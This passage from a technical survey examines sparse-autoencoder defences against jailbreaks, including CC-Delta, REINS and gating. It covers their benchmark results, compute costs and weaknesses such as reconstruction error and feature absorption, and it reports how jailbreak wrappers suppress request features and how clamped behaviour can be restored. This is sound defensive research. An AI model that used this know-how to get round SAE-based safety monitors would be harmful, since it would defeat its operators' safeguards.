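CC-Delta starts from pairs of prompts, each made up of a plain harmful request $x$ and a jailbreak $\tilde x$ that contains the same request word for word inside a longer text. Assogba and colleagues call such attacks wrappers, and call attacks that rephrase the request rewriters. The model is more likely to refuse the plain request, so a difference between its activations on the two prompts may show how the wrapper affects the model.

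CC-Delta finds the tokens of the request inside the jailbreak and compares only those, since a comparison of the whole prompts would mostly pick up the wrapper's own words. These tokens are the same in both prompts, but their activations differ because the surrounding context has changed. A tokeniser may split words differently at the edges of the request, so the matching allows up to three mismatched tokens there.

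For pair $i$, the method averages each feature over the $T$ matched tokens and subtracts:

$$d^{(i)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t^{(i)} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde z_t^{(i)} .$$

A positive value means the feature was more active in the plain request. Repeating this for $N$ pairs gives $N$ differences for each feature.

CC-Delta then discards any feature whose difference is non-zero in more than 95% of the pairs. A change that occurs in almost every pair is more likely to come from the format of the prompts than from the jailbreak. Leaving this filter out made the trade-off worse.

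CC-Delta applies a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the remaining features, which checks whether paired differences are consistently positive or negative. The test drops the zeros, ranks the other differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the wrapper had no consistent effect, the positive and negative differences would each account for about half of the rank total. The test does not assume that the differences follow a bell curve, so it suits features that are zero most of the time. CC-Delta runs it once for increases and once for decreases.

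Testing so many features creates false positives. With 65,536 features and a threshold of 5%, chance alone could let through about 3,300 in each direction. CC-Delta therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q, \qquad q = 0.05,$$

and accepts the first $k$ features. Under the usual assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features at or below 5%. A feature stays in only if it passes in exactly one direction.

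The survivors receive a rank according to their standardised median shift,

$$R_f = \frac{\lvert \operatorname{median}(\mathcal D_f) \rvert}{\operatorname{std}(\mathcal D_f) + \epsilon},$$

where $\mathcal D_f$ is the set of differences for feature $f$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The median limits the influence of a few extreme pairs, and dividing by the standard deviation makes features with different scales comparable.

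The following numbers are invented to show how the steps work together on eight pairs.

| Feature | Differences in eight pairs (invented) | Mean | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 3, 2, 0, 3, 2, 2 | 2.0 | Passes, $R \approx 2/0.87 = 2.3$ |
| B | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 18 | 3.0 | Passes, $R \approx 1/5.7 = 0.18$ |
| C | 3, −3, 2, −2, 0, 4, −4, 1 | 0.1 | Fails the Wilcoxon test |
| D | 5, 5, 6, 5, 5, 6, 5, 5 | 5.3 | Fails the 95% filter |

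A ranking by mean would put D first, then B, then A. CC-Delta removes D because D changes in every pair, and it ranks A far above B because most of B's mean comes from one pair. C changes a lot, but its positive differences receive only about half of the rank points (14.5 of 28).

The defence then uses the $n$ highest-ranked features. It adds $\alpha\Delta_f$ to each one at every token except special formatting tokens, where $\Delta_f$ is the feature's mean difference and $\alpha$ is the strength. With $\alpha = 1.5$, feature A would go up by 3. The method pushes the activations back towards those of the undisguised request and relies on the model's existing training to refuse it, so it needs no feature for refusal or harm.

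The ranking can undervalue a feature that matters only for some kinds of attack. If a feature's difference is zero in more than half of the pairs, its median is zero and the formula gives it the lowest possible score. The p-values are also probably too small, because the real training pairs reuse each request in five wrappers and so are not independent.

### How well it worked

Assogba and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They collected 808 harmful requests from two benchmarks, split them in half, and applied twelve jailbreaks (six wrappers and six rewriters) that need only black-box access. They used five of the wrappers to make the 2,020 training pairs. The test set had 4,848 pairs, including some from the sixth wrapper and all six rewriters, which were not used in training. The paper reports 2,648 of these out-of-distribution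 pairs, although seven attacks on 404 requests would give 2,828.

The closest comparison is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which also adds a mean difference but computes it from the activations without an SAE. The self-reminder adds an instruction to behave responsibly before the prompt. Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes the model to stay safe while the training procedure disturbs its activations. Each table cell gives the safety score and then the average utility, both out of 100. CC-Delta and CAA run at the safest setting that lowers no utility measure by more than ten points, while the self-reminder and LAT have only one setting each.

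| Model | Undefended | CC-Delta | CAA | Self-reminder | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 60.4 / 70.5 | 60.1 / 74.8 | 91.3 / 65.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 99.3 / 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 57.3 / 80.8 | 64.1 / 85.1 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

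CC-Delta raised safety by 7 to 17 points within the limit. It clearly beat CAA on Llama and Qwen but almost tied with it on Gemma-2-9B. CC-Delta did better than CAA on unfamiliar attacks on all four models, and it kept an advantage against the adaptive attack PAIR.

The evidence for CC-Delta over the other methods is weaker. On Llama, the self-reminder gave more safety than CC-Delta without loss of utility. Circuit Breakers, a fine-tuning method that pushes the model's representations of harmful content away from their original form, reached a safety score of 74.3 on the same model, also without loss of utility. On Qwen, LAT had better safety and utility than CC-Delta. However, the fine-tuning methods used about twice as much training data, and operators can't adjust their strength after training. CC-Delta's adjustable strength is an advantage for an operator who wants different settings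 for different users.

CC-Delta mainly harmed instruction following. IFEval scores dropped by 7 to 9 points at these settings, while MMLU scores dropped by less than three. Across the models, IFEval scores fell roughly in line with the rise in safety. A wrapper works by giving instructions, so making the model less responsive to wrappers may also make it less responsive to ordinary instructions.

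Without a limit on lost utility, CC-Delta's safety score rose to about 99 on every model, but the replies became close to unreadable. On Qwen, fluency fell from 99.8 to 6.1 while MMLU fell only from 74.3 to 73.4, so a defender who checked MMLU alone would have missed the loss of fluency.

Assogba and colleagues measured over-refusal separately, using 16,072 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. As safety rose, the share of these requests that the model answered fell more slowly than its IFEval and fluency scores. This result is more encouraging than the one for the always-on refusal clamp, although the two experiments used different models and prompts.

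### Which parts of the method matter

The ablations, which remove or replace parts of the method, cover only Llama, the model on which CC-Delta had its largest lead over CAA. When Assogba and colleagues compared whole prompts instead of matched tokens, the trade-off got worse, with large drops in MMLU. It also got worse when they kept the matching but replaced the statistical test and the ranking with the size of the mean difference. With both changes, MMLU and fluency collapsed. The second ablation replaced the test and the ranking together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

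Matching tokens did not help CAA. When its vector was computed only from the request's tokens, increasing the steering strength no longer made the model safer. Matching seems to help only with a sparse code from which irrelevant changes can be filtered out, at least on this model.

The number of features matters too. Effective settings often used tens to hundreds of features, and Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier SAE defences had disappointing results partly because they changed only a few. This is consistent with the finding that several features contribute to refusal in Phi-3 Mini. But using many features weakens one of the main attractions of SAEs, because a person can't easily check a defence made of 200 features with unhelpful labels.

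It is not clear what the selected features respond to. All of the top 25 on Llama were less active in the jailbreaks than in the plain requests, and 19 never fired in the jailbreaks. Assogba and colleagues infer that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features of the original request instead of introducing new ones. But the average values of those 19 features in the plain requests all lie between 10.7 and 11.2, which is surprisingly uniform for features with such varied labels. A plain request comes at the start of the user's message, while a wrapper often puts other text before it, so some of these features may only mark a position near the start. A control with harmless wrappers of similar length would separate the effect of position from that of the disguise.

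### How much work remains for a person

CC-Delta automates the choice of features and their direction. It uses only prompts, so nobody has to generate or grade harmful answers to select the features. A defender with a list of requests and a few wrappers can easily produce thousands of pairs.

The method still needs a source of wrappers, and the training attack must contain the request verbatim, because an attack that rewrites every request provides no matching tokens. The features transferred to attacks that rewrite requests in the tests, but if a new kind of rewriting attack got through, the defender couldn't use examples of it to update the selection.

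The layer also has to be found by search. Assogba and colleagues started in the middle of each model and tried the neighbouring layers, except for Qwen, where they had only one SAE. They then varied the number of features and the strength together. Safety and utility changed fairly smoothly across this grid, so a standard optimiser could probably find a good setting with fewer trials. Each trial would still require generating and grading answers to harmful prompts and running the utility benchmarks.

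### Selecting features for each prompt

CC-Delta selects its features once, before deployment. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a defence that selects some of its features again for each prompt. It weakens features that support the harmful answer and strengthens features that accompany refusal.

To find the features to lower, REINS first lets the undefended model begin its answer, stopping at the first sentence or line break or after at most 32 tokens. It keeps the words from this opening that also appear in the prompt, apart from common words such as articles, and treats them as a target $p_x$. (If no words remain, it uses more of the opening.) The user never sees this text. REINS then estimates how much each feature supports the target by multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient of the target's log-probability:

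$$A_f(x) = \sum_t z_{t,f}\, \frac{\partial \log P(p_x \mid x)}{\partial z_{t,f}} .$$

The gradient shows how a small change in the feature would affect the probability, so the score reflects the feature's estimated effect on the output, not just its activity. The method sets the features with the highest positive scores to zero for the whole answer.

The features to raise stay the same for all prompts. REINS compares a feature's average activation while the model writes refusals, $\mu^{\text{ref}}$, with its averages on neutral answers and on harmful answers:

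$$\Delta_f = \mu_f^{\text{ref}} - \max\{\mu_f^{\text{neu}},\ \mu_f^{\text{harm}}\} .$$

A feature gets a low score if it is active in all assistant replies or in harmful ones. REINS adds a multiple of $\Delta_f$ to the highest-scoring features during the first eight tokens of the answer, which determine whether the model refuses or complies.

The main test used GUISE, a set of 900 harmful requests that Ding and colleagues presented as ordinary tasks, such as writing a screenplay or carrying out a security audit. They kept a third of the prompts for evaluation. The model was Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which lacks the instruction tuning that produces reliable refusals. They had also revised weak prompts until this model answered more of them, which partly explains its high rate of harmful answers.

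| Measure (%) | Undefended | CorrSteer-A | REINS | REINS with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 90.3 | 43.7 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| Clear refusals | 3.7 | 23.7 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| Collapsed answers | 0.3 | 20.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 50.0 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 49.9 |
| GPQA accuracy | 40.0 | 42.0 | 35.1 | 40.0 |
| Benchmark answers changed | 0.0 | 16.6 | 26.4 | 0.1 |

CorrSteer-A, the strongest competing method, selects features whose activity correlates with refusals among the model's own answers. The undefended model almost never refused here, so CorrSteer-A had few refusals to use. REINS avoids this problem by generating its own refusal examples. One in five answers under CorrSteer-A was broken rather than a refusal, and attack success rate (ASR) alone would have counted these as successful defences.

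Lowering alone reduced harmful answers but often led to vague, harmless text, while raising alone produced more refusals but left many answers harmful. Combining the two also worked on the smaller Qwen3.5-2B-Base, where harmful answers fell from 88.7% to 24.8%, but 12.8% of the answers collapsed.

The baseline that Ding and colleagues attribute to O'Brien and colleagues suppresses 40 features that are more active on harmful prompts. O'Brien and colleagues instead used a clamp to raise a refusal feature, so we can learn little about their clamp from the baseline's poor result.

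The gate in the last column tests the prompt's SAE features. It averages them over the prompt and computes the average's cosine similarity with a fixed pattern of 256 features that separates harmful from harmless prompts. On the 4B model, it opened for 99.3% of the harmful test prompts and 3.5% of the others. This is good evidence that a gate can remove most of the side effects of an SAE defence, as *CLEAR* found for an adapter. But the harmful test prompts came from the same collection as the ones used to set the gate's threshold, and nobody had revised them to get past the gate.

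REINS automates more of the feature selection than CC-Delta does, but it has more settings. For the 4B model, Ding and colleagues chose 12 features to lower, all from layer 14 or later, and two to raise, at a scale of 5.5. For the 2B model, they chose eight to lower and eight to raise, at a scale of 5.0. They also wrote the refusal instructions and answers and trained an SAE for every layer.

REINS also uses text descriptions. It adjusts its scores with fixed weights that depend on the kind of text in which a feature is active. For example, a feature that is active in refusal or safety contexts keeps only 15% of its score as a candidate for lowering. Descriptions seem more defensible for correcting a score based on estimated effects than as the sole reason to choose a feature.

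### Features with similar neighbours

Both methods still score features one at a time, and the highest-scoring features do not necessarily make the best set. As Liu and colleagues increased the number of selected features from 100 to 1,500 for four scoring methods, steering improved quickly at first, then levelled off or declined. They also kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from the next 100. Some of these sets beat the top 100, but the best of 32 random draws would probably look good by luck alone, so it needs a fresh test.

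One likely cause is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a concept among several similar features. One of these features may score highly while another with a similar effect ranks much lower. Liu and colleagues therefore take a smaller core of high-scoring features and add the features with the most similar directions, giving less weight to less similar additions.

Adding neighbours improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of two models, three tasks and four scoring methods, but in 19 of them the gain was below two percentage points. The tasks were detoxification, sentiment and conflicts between a model's memory and the text it is given. The largest gain was on Llama-2-7B, where the share of successfully detoxified outputs rose from 80.8% to 85.3% for features chosen by mean difference. Taking ten times as many features did worse than adding neighbours. It is not yet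 known whether the method helps against jailbreaks.

### Predicting the strength

A similar geometric idea may save some of the search for a strength. In September, Khan and colleagues asked whether the decoder's weights alone can tell a defender which features are easy to steer. They defined the cost of steering a feature as the smallest strength that raises the refusal rate by ten percentage points:

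$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\},$$

where $B$ is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses. They measured it at eight strengths between 0.25 and 20. For each feature they also computed the average cosine similarity between its direction and its 50 nearest neighbours, which requires no run of the model.

Features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less steering strength. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing the activation by 10 along one also moves it by 3 along the other. Neighbours that also promote refusal add to the effect. On Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were on average about 3.4 times more aligned with the general refusal direction than the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

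The prediction is useful for ranking features but not for setting their strength. The strongest rank correlation between crowding and the strength needed was −0.55, for 73 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but a regression predicting the strength itself explained almost none of the variation. On Llama-3.1-8B the correlations were between −0.16 and −0.27. The link weakened in the deepest layers tested. On Qwen3-8B, crowding was unrelated to the strength needed among the features that responded, and the features that never reached the threshold tended to lie in more crowded neighbourhoods, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

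Khan and colleagues used a keyword check that caught only 57.5% of refusals in a sample, so a defence may need less strength than they report, and the correlations may be somewhat stronger. More importantly, they have not yet measured side effects. A defence needs less strength when a feature's neighbourhood is crowded, but it may then also affect features unrelated to refusal. A defender who chose the features that need the least strength could therefore end up with the most disruptive ones.

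## How cheap can the defence be?

CC-Delta needs an SAE to choose its features, but the finished defence can run without one. The compute needed to run a defence, which recurs with every token, is therefore separate from the compute needed to build it, which is spent once for each model and layer. Running a defence adds between almost nothing and about a tenth of the model's own compute, depending on how the defence uses the SAE's code.

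### A fixed shift needs no SAE

Let $s = \alpha\,(m \odot \Delta)$ be the shift that CC-Delta adds to the code. With the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat h$ added back, the whole procedure reduces to adding a single vector:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h' &= W_{\text{dec}}(z + s) + b_{\text{dec}} + e \\
&= (W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}) + W_{\text{dec}}\,s + e \\
&= \hat h + W_{\text{dec}}\,s + (h - \hat h) \\
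&= h + v, \qquad v = W_{\text{dec}}\,s .
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line holds because the decoder only multiplies and adds. In the third line, the reconstruction $\hat h$ appears with both signs and cancels, which removes everything that depends on the encoder. The result is therefore the same for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, however accurate the reconstruction is. For Gemma-2-9B, $v$ is a list of 3,584 numbers, which takes about 7 kilobytes to store and 3,584 additions per token to apply.

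Assogba and colleagues checked this by running both versions on their four models. The results differed by less than 0.2 parts per million on average and about 15 parts per million on the worst token, small enough to be rounding error.

The shortcut works only if the defence keeps the error, uses the same $s$ for every input, and makes no other change to the code before decoding. For example, a defence that stopped features from going below zero would first need each feature's value. CC-Delta has no such rule, so a downward shift can give a feature a negative value, which the SAE itself would never produce.

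Contrastive activation addition (CAA) also has the form $h + v$, so CC-Delta and CAA take the same compute to run, and the SAE only affects which vector the operator adds. Shifts along a single feature, as in *Qwen-Scope* and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, take equally little compute. Changing the strength only requires rescaling $v$. An operator could store the vectors for a thousand different settings in about 7 megabytes.

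### Clamps and detectors need part of the SAE

A clamp depends on the current value of each feature it changes. For a set of features $T$, with the error kept,

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in T} (c_i - z_i)\, d_i, \qquad z_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's row in the encoder. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, $z_i$ doesn't depend on any other feature, so the defender can keep the rows and directions for $T$ and delete the rest of the SAE. Each row and each direction takes about $2d$ operations, counting multiplications and additions separately. Clamping 100 features in Gemma-2-9B therefore takes $4 \times 3{,}584 \times 100 \approx 1.4$ million operations per token. The model has about 9.2 billion weights and uses each about once per token, which makes roughly 18.5 billion operations. The clamp adds less than 0.01%. A detector needs only the encoder rows, so it costs half as much.

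TopK removes most of this saving, because the defence usually has to compute the sums for all features to find the $k$ largest, even if it clamps only one feature. It can skip this step on tokens where every clamped feature has a negative sum, since those features are inactive whatever the other sums are. A defender could replace the TopK rule with a fixed threshold for each chosen feature, but the features would then be active on different tokens, and the defender would have to test the defence again.

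SAE insertion needs the whole encoder under every rule, because all the active features contribute to the reconstruction. The decoder can skip features whose value is zero, so it has little to compute when only 100 are active. A simple implementation multiplies by the full decoder matrix anyway, which doubles the total compute. A clamp that drops the reconstruction error takes about as much compute as insertion.

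The table gives estimates for one SAE with 131,072 features on Gemma-2-9B, with weights stored as 16-bit numbers. They leave out the model's attention over earlier tokens, which adds to the model's own computation on long texts.

| Use | What has to run | Operations per token | Share of the model's compute | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift, error kept | One addition of $v$ | 3,584 | Below 0.0001% | 7 KB |
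| Detector, 100 features, ReLU or JumpReLU | 100 encoder rows | 0.7 million | 0.004% | 0.7 MB |
| Clamp, 100 features, ReLU or JumpReLU | 100 rows and directions | 1.4 million | 0.008% | 1.4 MB |
| Clamp, 100 features, TopK | Whole encoder, 100 directions | 0.94 billion | 5% | 0.94 GB |
| SAE insertion, skipping zeros | Whole encoder, active directions | 0.94 billion | 5% | 1.9 GB |
| SAE insertion, full matrices | Whole encoder and decoder | 1.9 billion | 10% | 1.9 GB |

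This SAE has about 940 million weights. One with 16,384 features has 117 million, so using it would cut the last row to 1.3% of the model's compute and 0.23 GB. The 16-bit format seems safe. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Gemma Scope*, a public suite of SAEs for Gemma 2. Switching both the SAE and the model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers had a negligible effect on how well the model worked with the SAE's reconstructed activations. The researchers left more aggressive compression of SAEs as an open question.

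The percentages depend heavily on the model. An SAE's size is proportional to the number of features times $d$, while the model's size is roughly proportional to its number of layers times $d^2$, so the same number of features adds proportionally more to a small model. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the guide to the SAEs for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, generally recommends about 64,000 or 256,000 features. With $d = 2{,}560$, an SAE of the larger size has 1.3 billion weights, about a third as many as the language model.

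Mixture-of-experts models are another awkward case because they use only some of their weights for each token. The larger *Qwen-Scope* SAE for Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 540 million weights and adds less than 2% to the model's memory use. But the model uses only about 3 billion weights per token, so running the SAE with full matrices would add roughly a sixth to its compute.

Covering several layers multiplies the memory and compute needed. Full SAEs of 131,072 features at all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B would have over four times as many weights as the model. Clamping a few JumpReLU features at each layer would still take little memory and compute, because the defender keeps only the encoder rows and decoder directions for those features.

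### Measured time

Operation counts don't translate directly into waiting time. Assogba and colleagues timed both versions of their shift, and the saving was large:

| Model | SAE features | One vector (ms per token) | Full SAE (ms per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 0.071 | 0.916 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 131,000 | 0.073 | 2.039 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131,000 | 0.076 | 2.221 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 131,000 | 0.077 | 2.040 |

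The time for the full SAE depends on the size of the SAE, not the size of the model. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B have the same $d$ and number of features, and their times are almost identical. The time for the single vector hardly varies from about 0.07 milliseconds. A GPU needs far less than that for a few thousand additions, so most of the time is probably software overhead.

Assogba and colleagues express the difference as a ratio of 13 to 29. A user would notice a much smaller slowdown, because the model accounts for most of the waiting time. Suppose a GPU reads 2 terabytes per second from its memory and serves one user at a time. It must read Gemma-2-9B's 18.5 GB of weights for each new token, which takes about 9 milliseconds. An extra 2 milliseconds would slow generation by a little over 20%, about twice the slowdown predicted from the operation count. One likely reason is that the standard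 procedure decodes twice, once for the shifted code and once to find the error.

### The cost of acting selectively

The single vector takes so little computation because it is applied the same way to every input, which means it also affects harmless requests. A gate can limit the damage, but it needs some computation to tell harmless requests from attacks.

That computation can be small. A gate that reads 100 JumpReLU features adds 0.7 million operations for each token of the prompt, and the shift that follows adds almost nothing. If the gate reads the layer that the defence changes, it need not delay the answer much either. A model normally processes the tokens of a prompt together, one layer at a time, so the gate can average its features over the whole prompt at layer 20 and trigger the shift, if needed, before layer 21 begins. If the gate read later layers, the system would have to process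 flagged prompts again from the steered layer onwards.

Other ways of making a defence selective take far more compute. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used as a gate has nearly twice as many weights as Phi-3 Mini, so it almost triples the compute needed to read a prompt. REINS has to generate a hidden opening and compute gradients for each prompt, and a gradient calculation typically takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary pass through the model. A gate can avoid these steps for most harmless prompts.

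Clamping features to zero while keeping the error is selective even without a gate. For 100 features, it takes 1.4 million operations, about 400 times as many as the single vector but still negligible next to the model. Compute is therefore a poor reason for a defender with a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE to prefer a shift to a clamp.

### What it costs to train an SAE

Most published figures are for whole suites of SAEs, which cover far more layers than a defence needs. The main *Gemma Scope* release contains more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. Lieberum and colleagues report that training them took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and Google DeepMind (2024) puts it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

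Training a single SAE with 131,072 features on 8 billion tokens, in batches of 4,096, takes about 1.95 million steps. Lieberum and colleagues report 45 milliseconds per step on eight TPUv3 chips, so the training would take about 24 hours. Producing the activations also requires running Gemma-2-9B up to the middle layer, which takes roughly $7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, compared with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ for training the SAE. The total is around 0.2% of the compute for the whole suite.

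Storage can be a bigger obstacle than compute. Eight billion activations from one layer of Gemma-2-9B fill about 100 tebibytes at 32-bit precision. Lieberum and colleagues kept them because they retrained SAEs many times with different settings, and regenerating the activations would have cost at least ten times as much as storing them. A defender who already knows the right settings could use each activation once and discard it.

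The second suite, described in *Gemma Scope 2* by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as the first suite, and trained more than a trillion parameters. Part of that went into related networks that model a layer's computation or span several layers. The defences described so far don't use these networks.

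The 2026 suites for Qwen models give a better idea of what a smaller budget allows. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues used 14 NVIDIA H20-3e GPUs and between 5 and 9 billion tokens of public educational web text. They covered every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, but only layers 0 to 8 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B. In their refusal experiments, they steered the smaller models at layers 18 and 19, and Assogba and colleagues also worked in the middle layers. The SAEs for Qwen3-8B therefore stop well before the layers where such defences have worked. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of Qwen3-8B, but its SAEs were trained on the base model, before instruction tuning.

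### Reusing an SAE after the model changes

Developers update models often, so how much a defence costs each year depends on whether an old SAE still works on a fine-tuned or compressed version of the model. The most common test applies an SAE trained on a base model to the instruction-tuned version.

Lieberum and colleagues ran this test on 1,024 answers from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Replacing activations with reconstructions from the base model's SAEs made next-token predictions only slightly worse than using SAEs trained on the chat model. The base model's SAEs compared less favourably on reconstruction error. They suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the average prediction. Those added features could be the important ones for a defence, because models learn much of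 their refusal behaviour during chat training.

Another weakness of the comparison is that neither set of SAEs learned from real conversations. The chat model's SAEs were trained on the same ordinary documents as the base model's, with chat formatting placed around them. For the newer suite, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the base model's SAEs on answers that the chat models had written. This converged faster than training from scratch, which suggests that an old SAE is at least a good starting point when it no longer fits the model exactly.

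*DLM-Scope* (2026) reports similar results for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base and instruction-tuned versions had nearly the same effect on the tuned model at five of the six layers tested, but their effects differed at the deepest, layer 27. If this result carries over to ordinary models, a defence in the middle of the network would avoid that problem.

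CC-Delta offers some evidence about defences specifically, because Assogba and colleagues used both kinds of SAE on instruction-tuned models. With lost utility limited to ten points, safety improved by 9 and 7 points on the two models with SAEs from the base model, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and by 14 and 17 points on the other two. Reused SAEs can therefore support a working defence, though possibly a weaker one. The difference could also come from the models themselves, since each kind of SAE was used on different models. *Gemma Scope* includes both kinds for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, so a direct comparison on one model would be easy to run.

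Some compression methods can disturb an SAE more than instruction tuning does. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tests existing SAEs on models after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. On Gemma 3 1B, the SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained before pruning. This rose to 7.7% when half the weights were removed by magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. It rose to only 2.4% when the same share was removed by Wanda, which also considers how large the inputs to each weight usually are. The paper concludes that people who prune moderately with Wanda can keep their existing SAEs.

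That conclusion is reasonable for reconstruction, but a detector depends on individual features. Under magnitude pruning, the average number of active features (L0) fell from 11.4 to 4.5. A detector with an old threshold could stop raising flags even though the model still produced harmful answers. The single vector has a different weakness, because it is still applied in the old direction even if that direction no longer has the same effect.

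A defender can check for both problems without training a new SAE. CC-Delta's selection uses about 2,000 pairs of prompts. Even at 1,000 tokens per pair, repeating the selection on the updated model would take 2 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for training an SAE. Most of the work would be searching for the right strength again.

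## What do the features miss?

A clamp fixes the values of a few features, but the model's later layers use the whole activation. A behaviour can therefore survive the clamp if it also depends on something those features leave out. In the earlier example, the activation (2, 1) has the code (1.5, 0, 0.5) and the error (0.2, 0.6), and the third feature, with direction $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, tracks a harmful subject. The activation's component along that direction is $0.6 \cdot 2 + 0.8 \cdot 1 = 2.0$, but only a quarter of it comes from the third feature.

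| Source | Component along $d_3$ | After the clamp, error kept | After the clamp, error dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Error | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

With the error kept, clamping the feature to zero only lowers the component from 2.0 to 1.5. The error still has a component of 0.6 along the clamped direction, which is more than the feature itself contributed. A later layer that detects the subject by measuring the activation along $d_3$ would still find most of what was there before. In general, if the directions have length one, a feature clamped to zero leaves

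$$d_i \cdot h' = d_i \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \ne i} z_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j) + d_i \cdot e ,$$

and the clamp controls none of the terms on the right.

The error in this example comes from a poor encoder, because the same two features would reproduce (2, 1) exactly if both had the value 1.25. Real encoders also miss the best values, but this explains little of their error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) replaced the encoder with a slower search for better feature values, and the unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%.

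### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues studied public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the activation, which splits the error into a predictable part and a remainder:

$$e = Bh + r .$$

$B$ predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. It would have predicted almost none if the error were random noise. Large SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. The SAEs therefore seem to consistently miss whole regions of activation space.

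The remainder $r$ may not consist of ordinary features. A new SAE trained on $r$ left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on $Bh$, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. The difference is modest and comes from the errors of a single SAE.

Both parts of the error affect what the model does. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction made Gemma 2 9B worse at predicting the next token, and adding back either part improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. But Engels and colleagues used ordinary text, so their results don't show whether the error carries anything relevant to harmful requests. In a white-box stress test reported in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026), Cui, Shen and Yang could usually restore suppressed behaviour while the clamp stayed on, mostly through the part of the activation that the SAE leaves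 unexplained.

### Features that stay silent

A feature can also fail to fire on text it appears to describe. One cause is absorption, which arises when one concept always implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traced it to the pressure for short codes. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so its activation might be $p + q$, where $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular directions of length one, $p$ for "starts with S" and $q$ for the word itself.

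An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features on this word, each with the value 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. The "short" feature can instead point along $p + q$, while the "starts with S" feature stays off. The reconstruction is just as exact, but only one feature is active, with the value $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. Training therefore favours the merged version, and the "starts with S" feature stays off on this word even though its label implies that it should be active.

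Chanin and colleagues found this case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. Feature 1085 is about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. After they removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085, switching the feature off no longer had much effect on the model's spelling answer.

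Absorption could defeat both a detector and a clamp. For example, a weapons feature might not activate on text about land mines because a land-mine feature has absorbed it. A detector that monitors the weapons feature would miss this text. Clamping the weapons feature to zero would change nothing, since it is already at zero, and the land-mine feature would still add the weapons direction to the activation.

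Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only clear cases, so it probably underestimates how often absorption occurs. However, they tested a spelling task, and the rates may be quite different for features related to safety. Ordinary feature splitting is easier to handle. For example, one SAE had separate features for words starting with a lower-case and an upper-case L, and a defender who finds both can use both.

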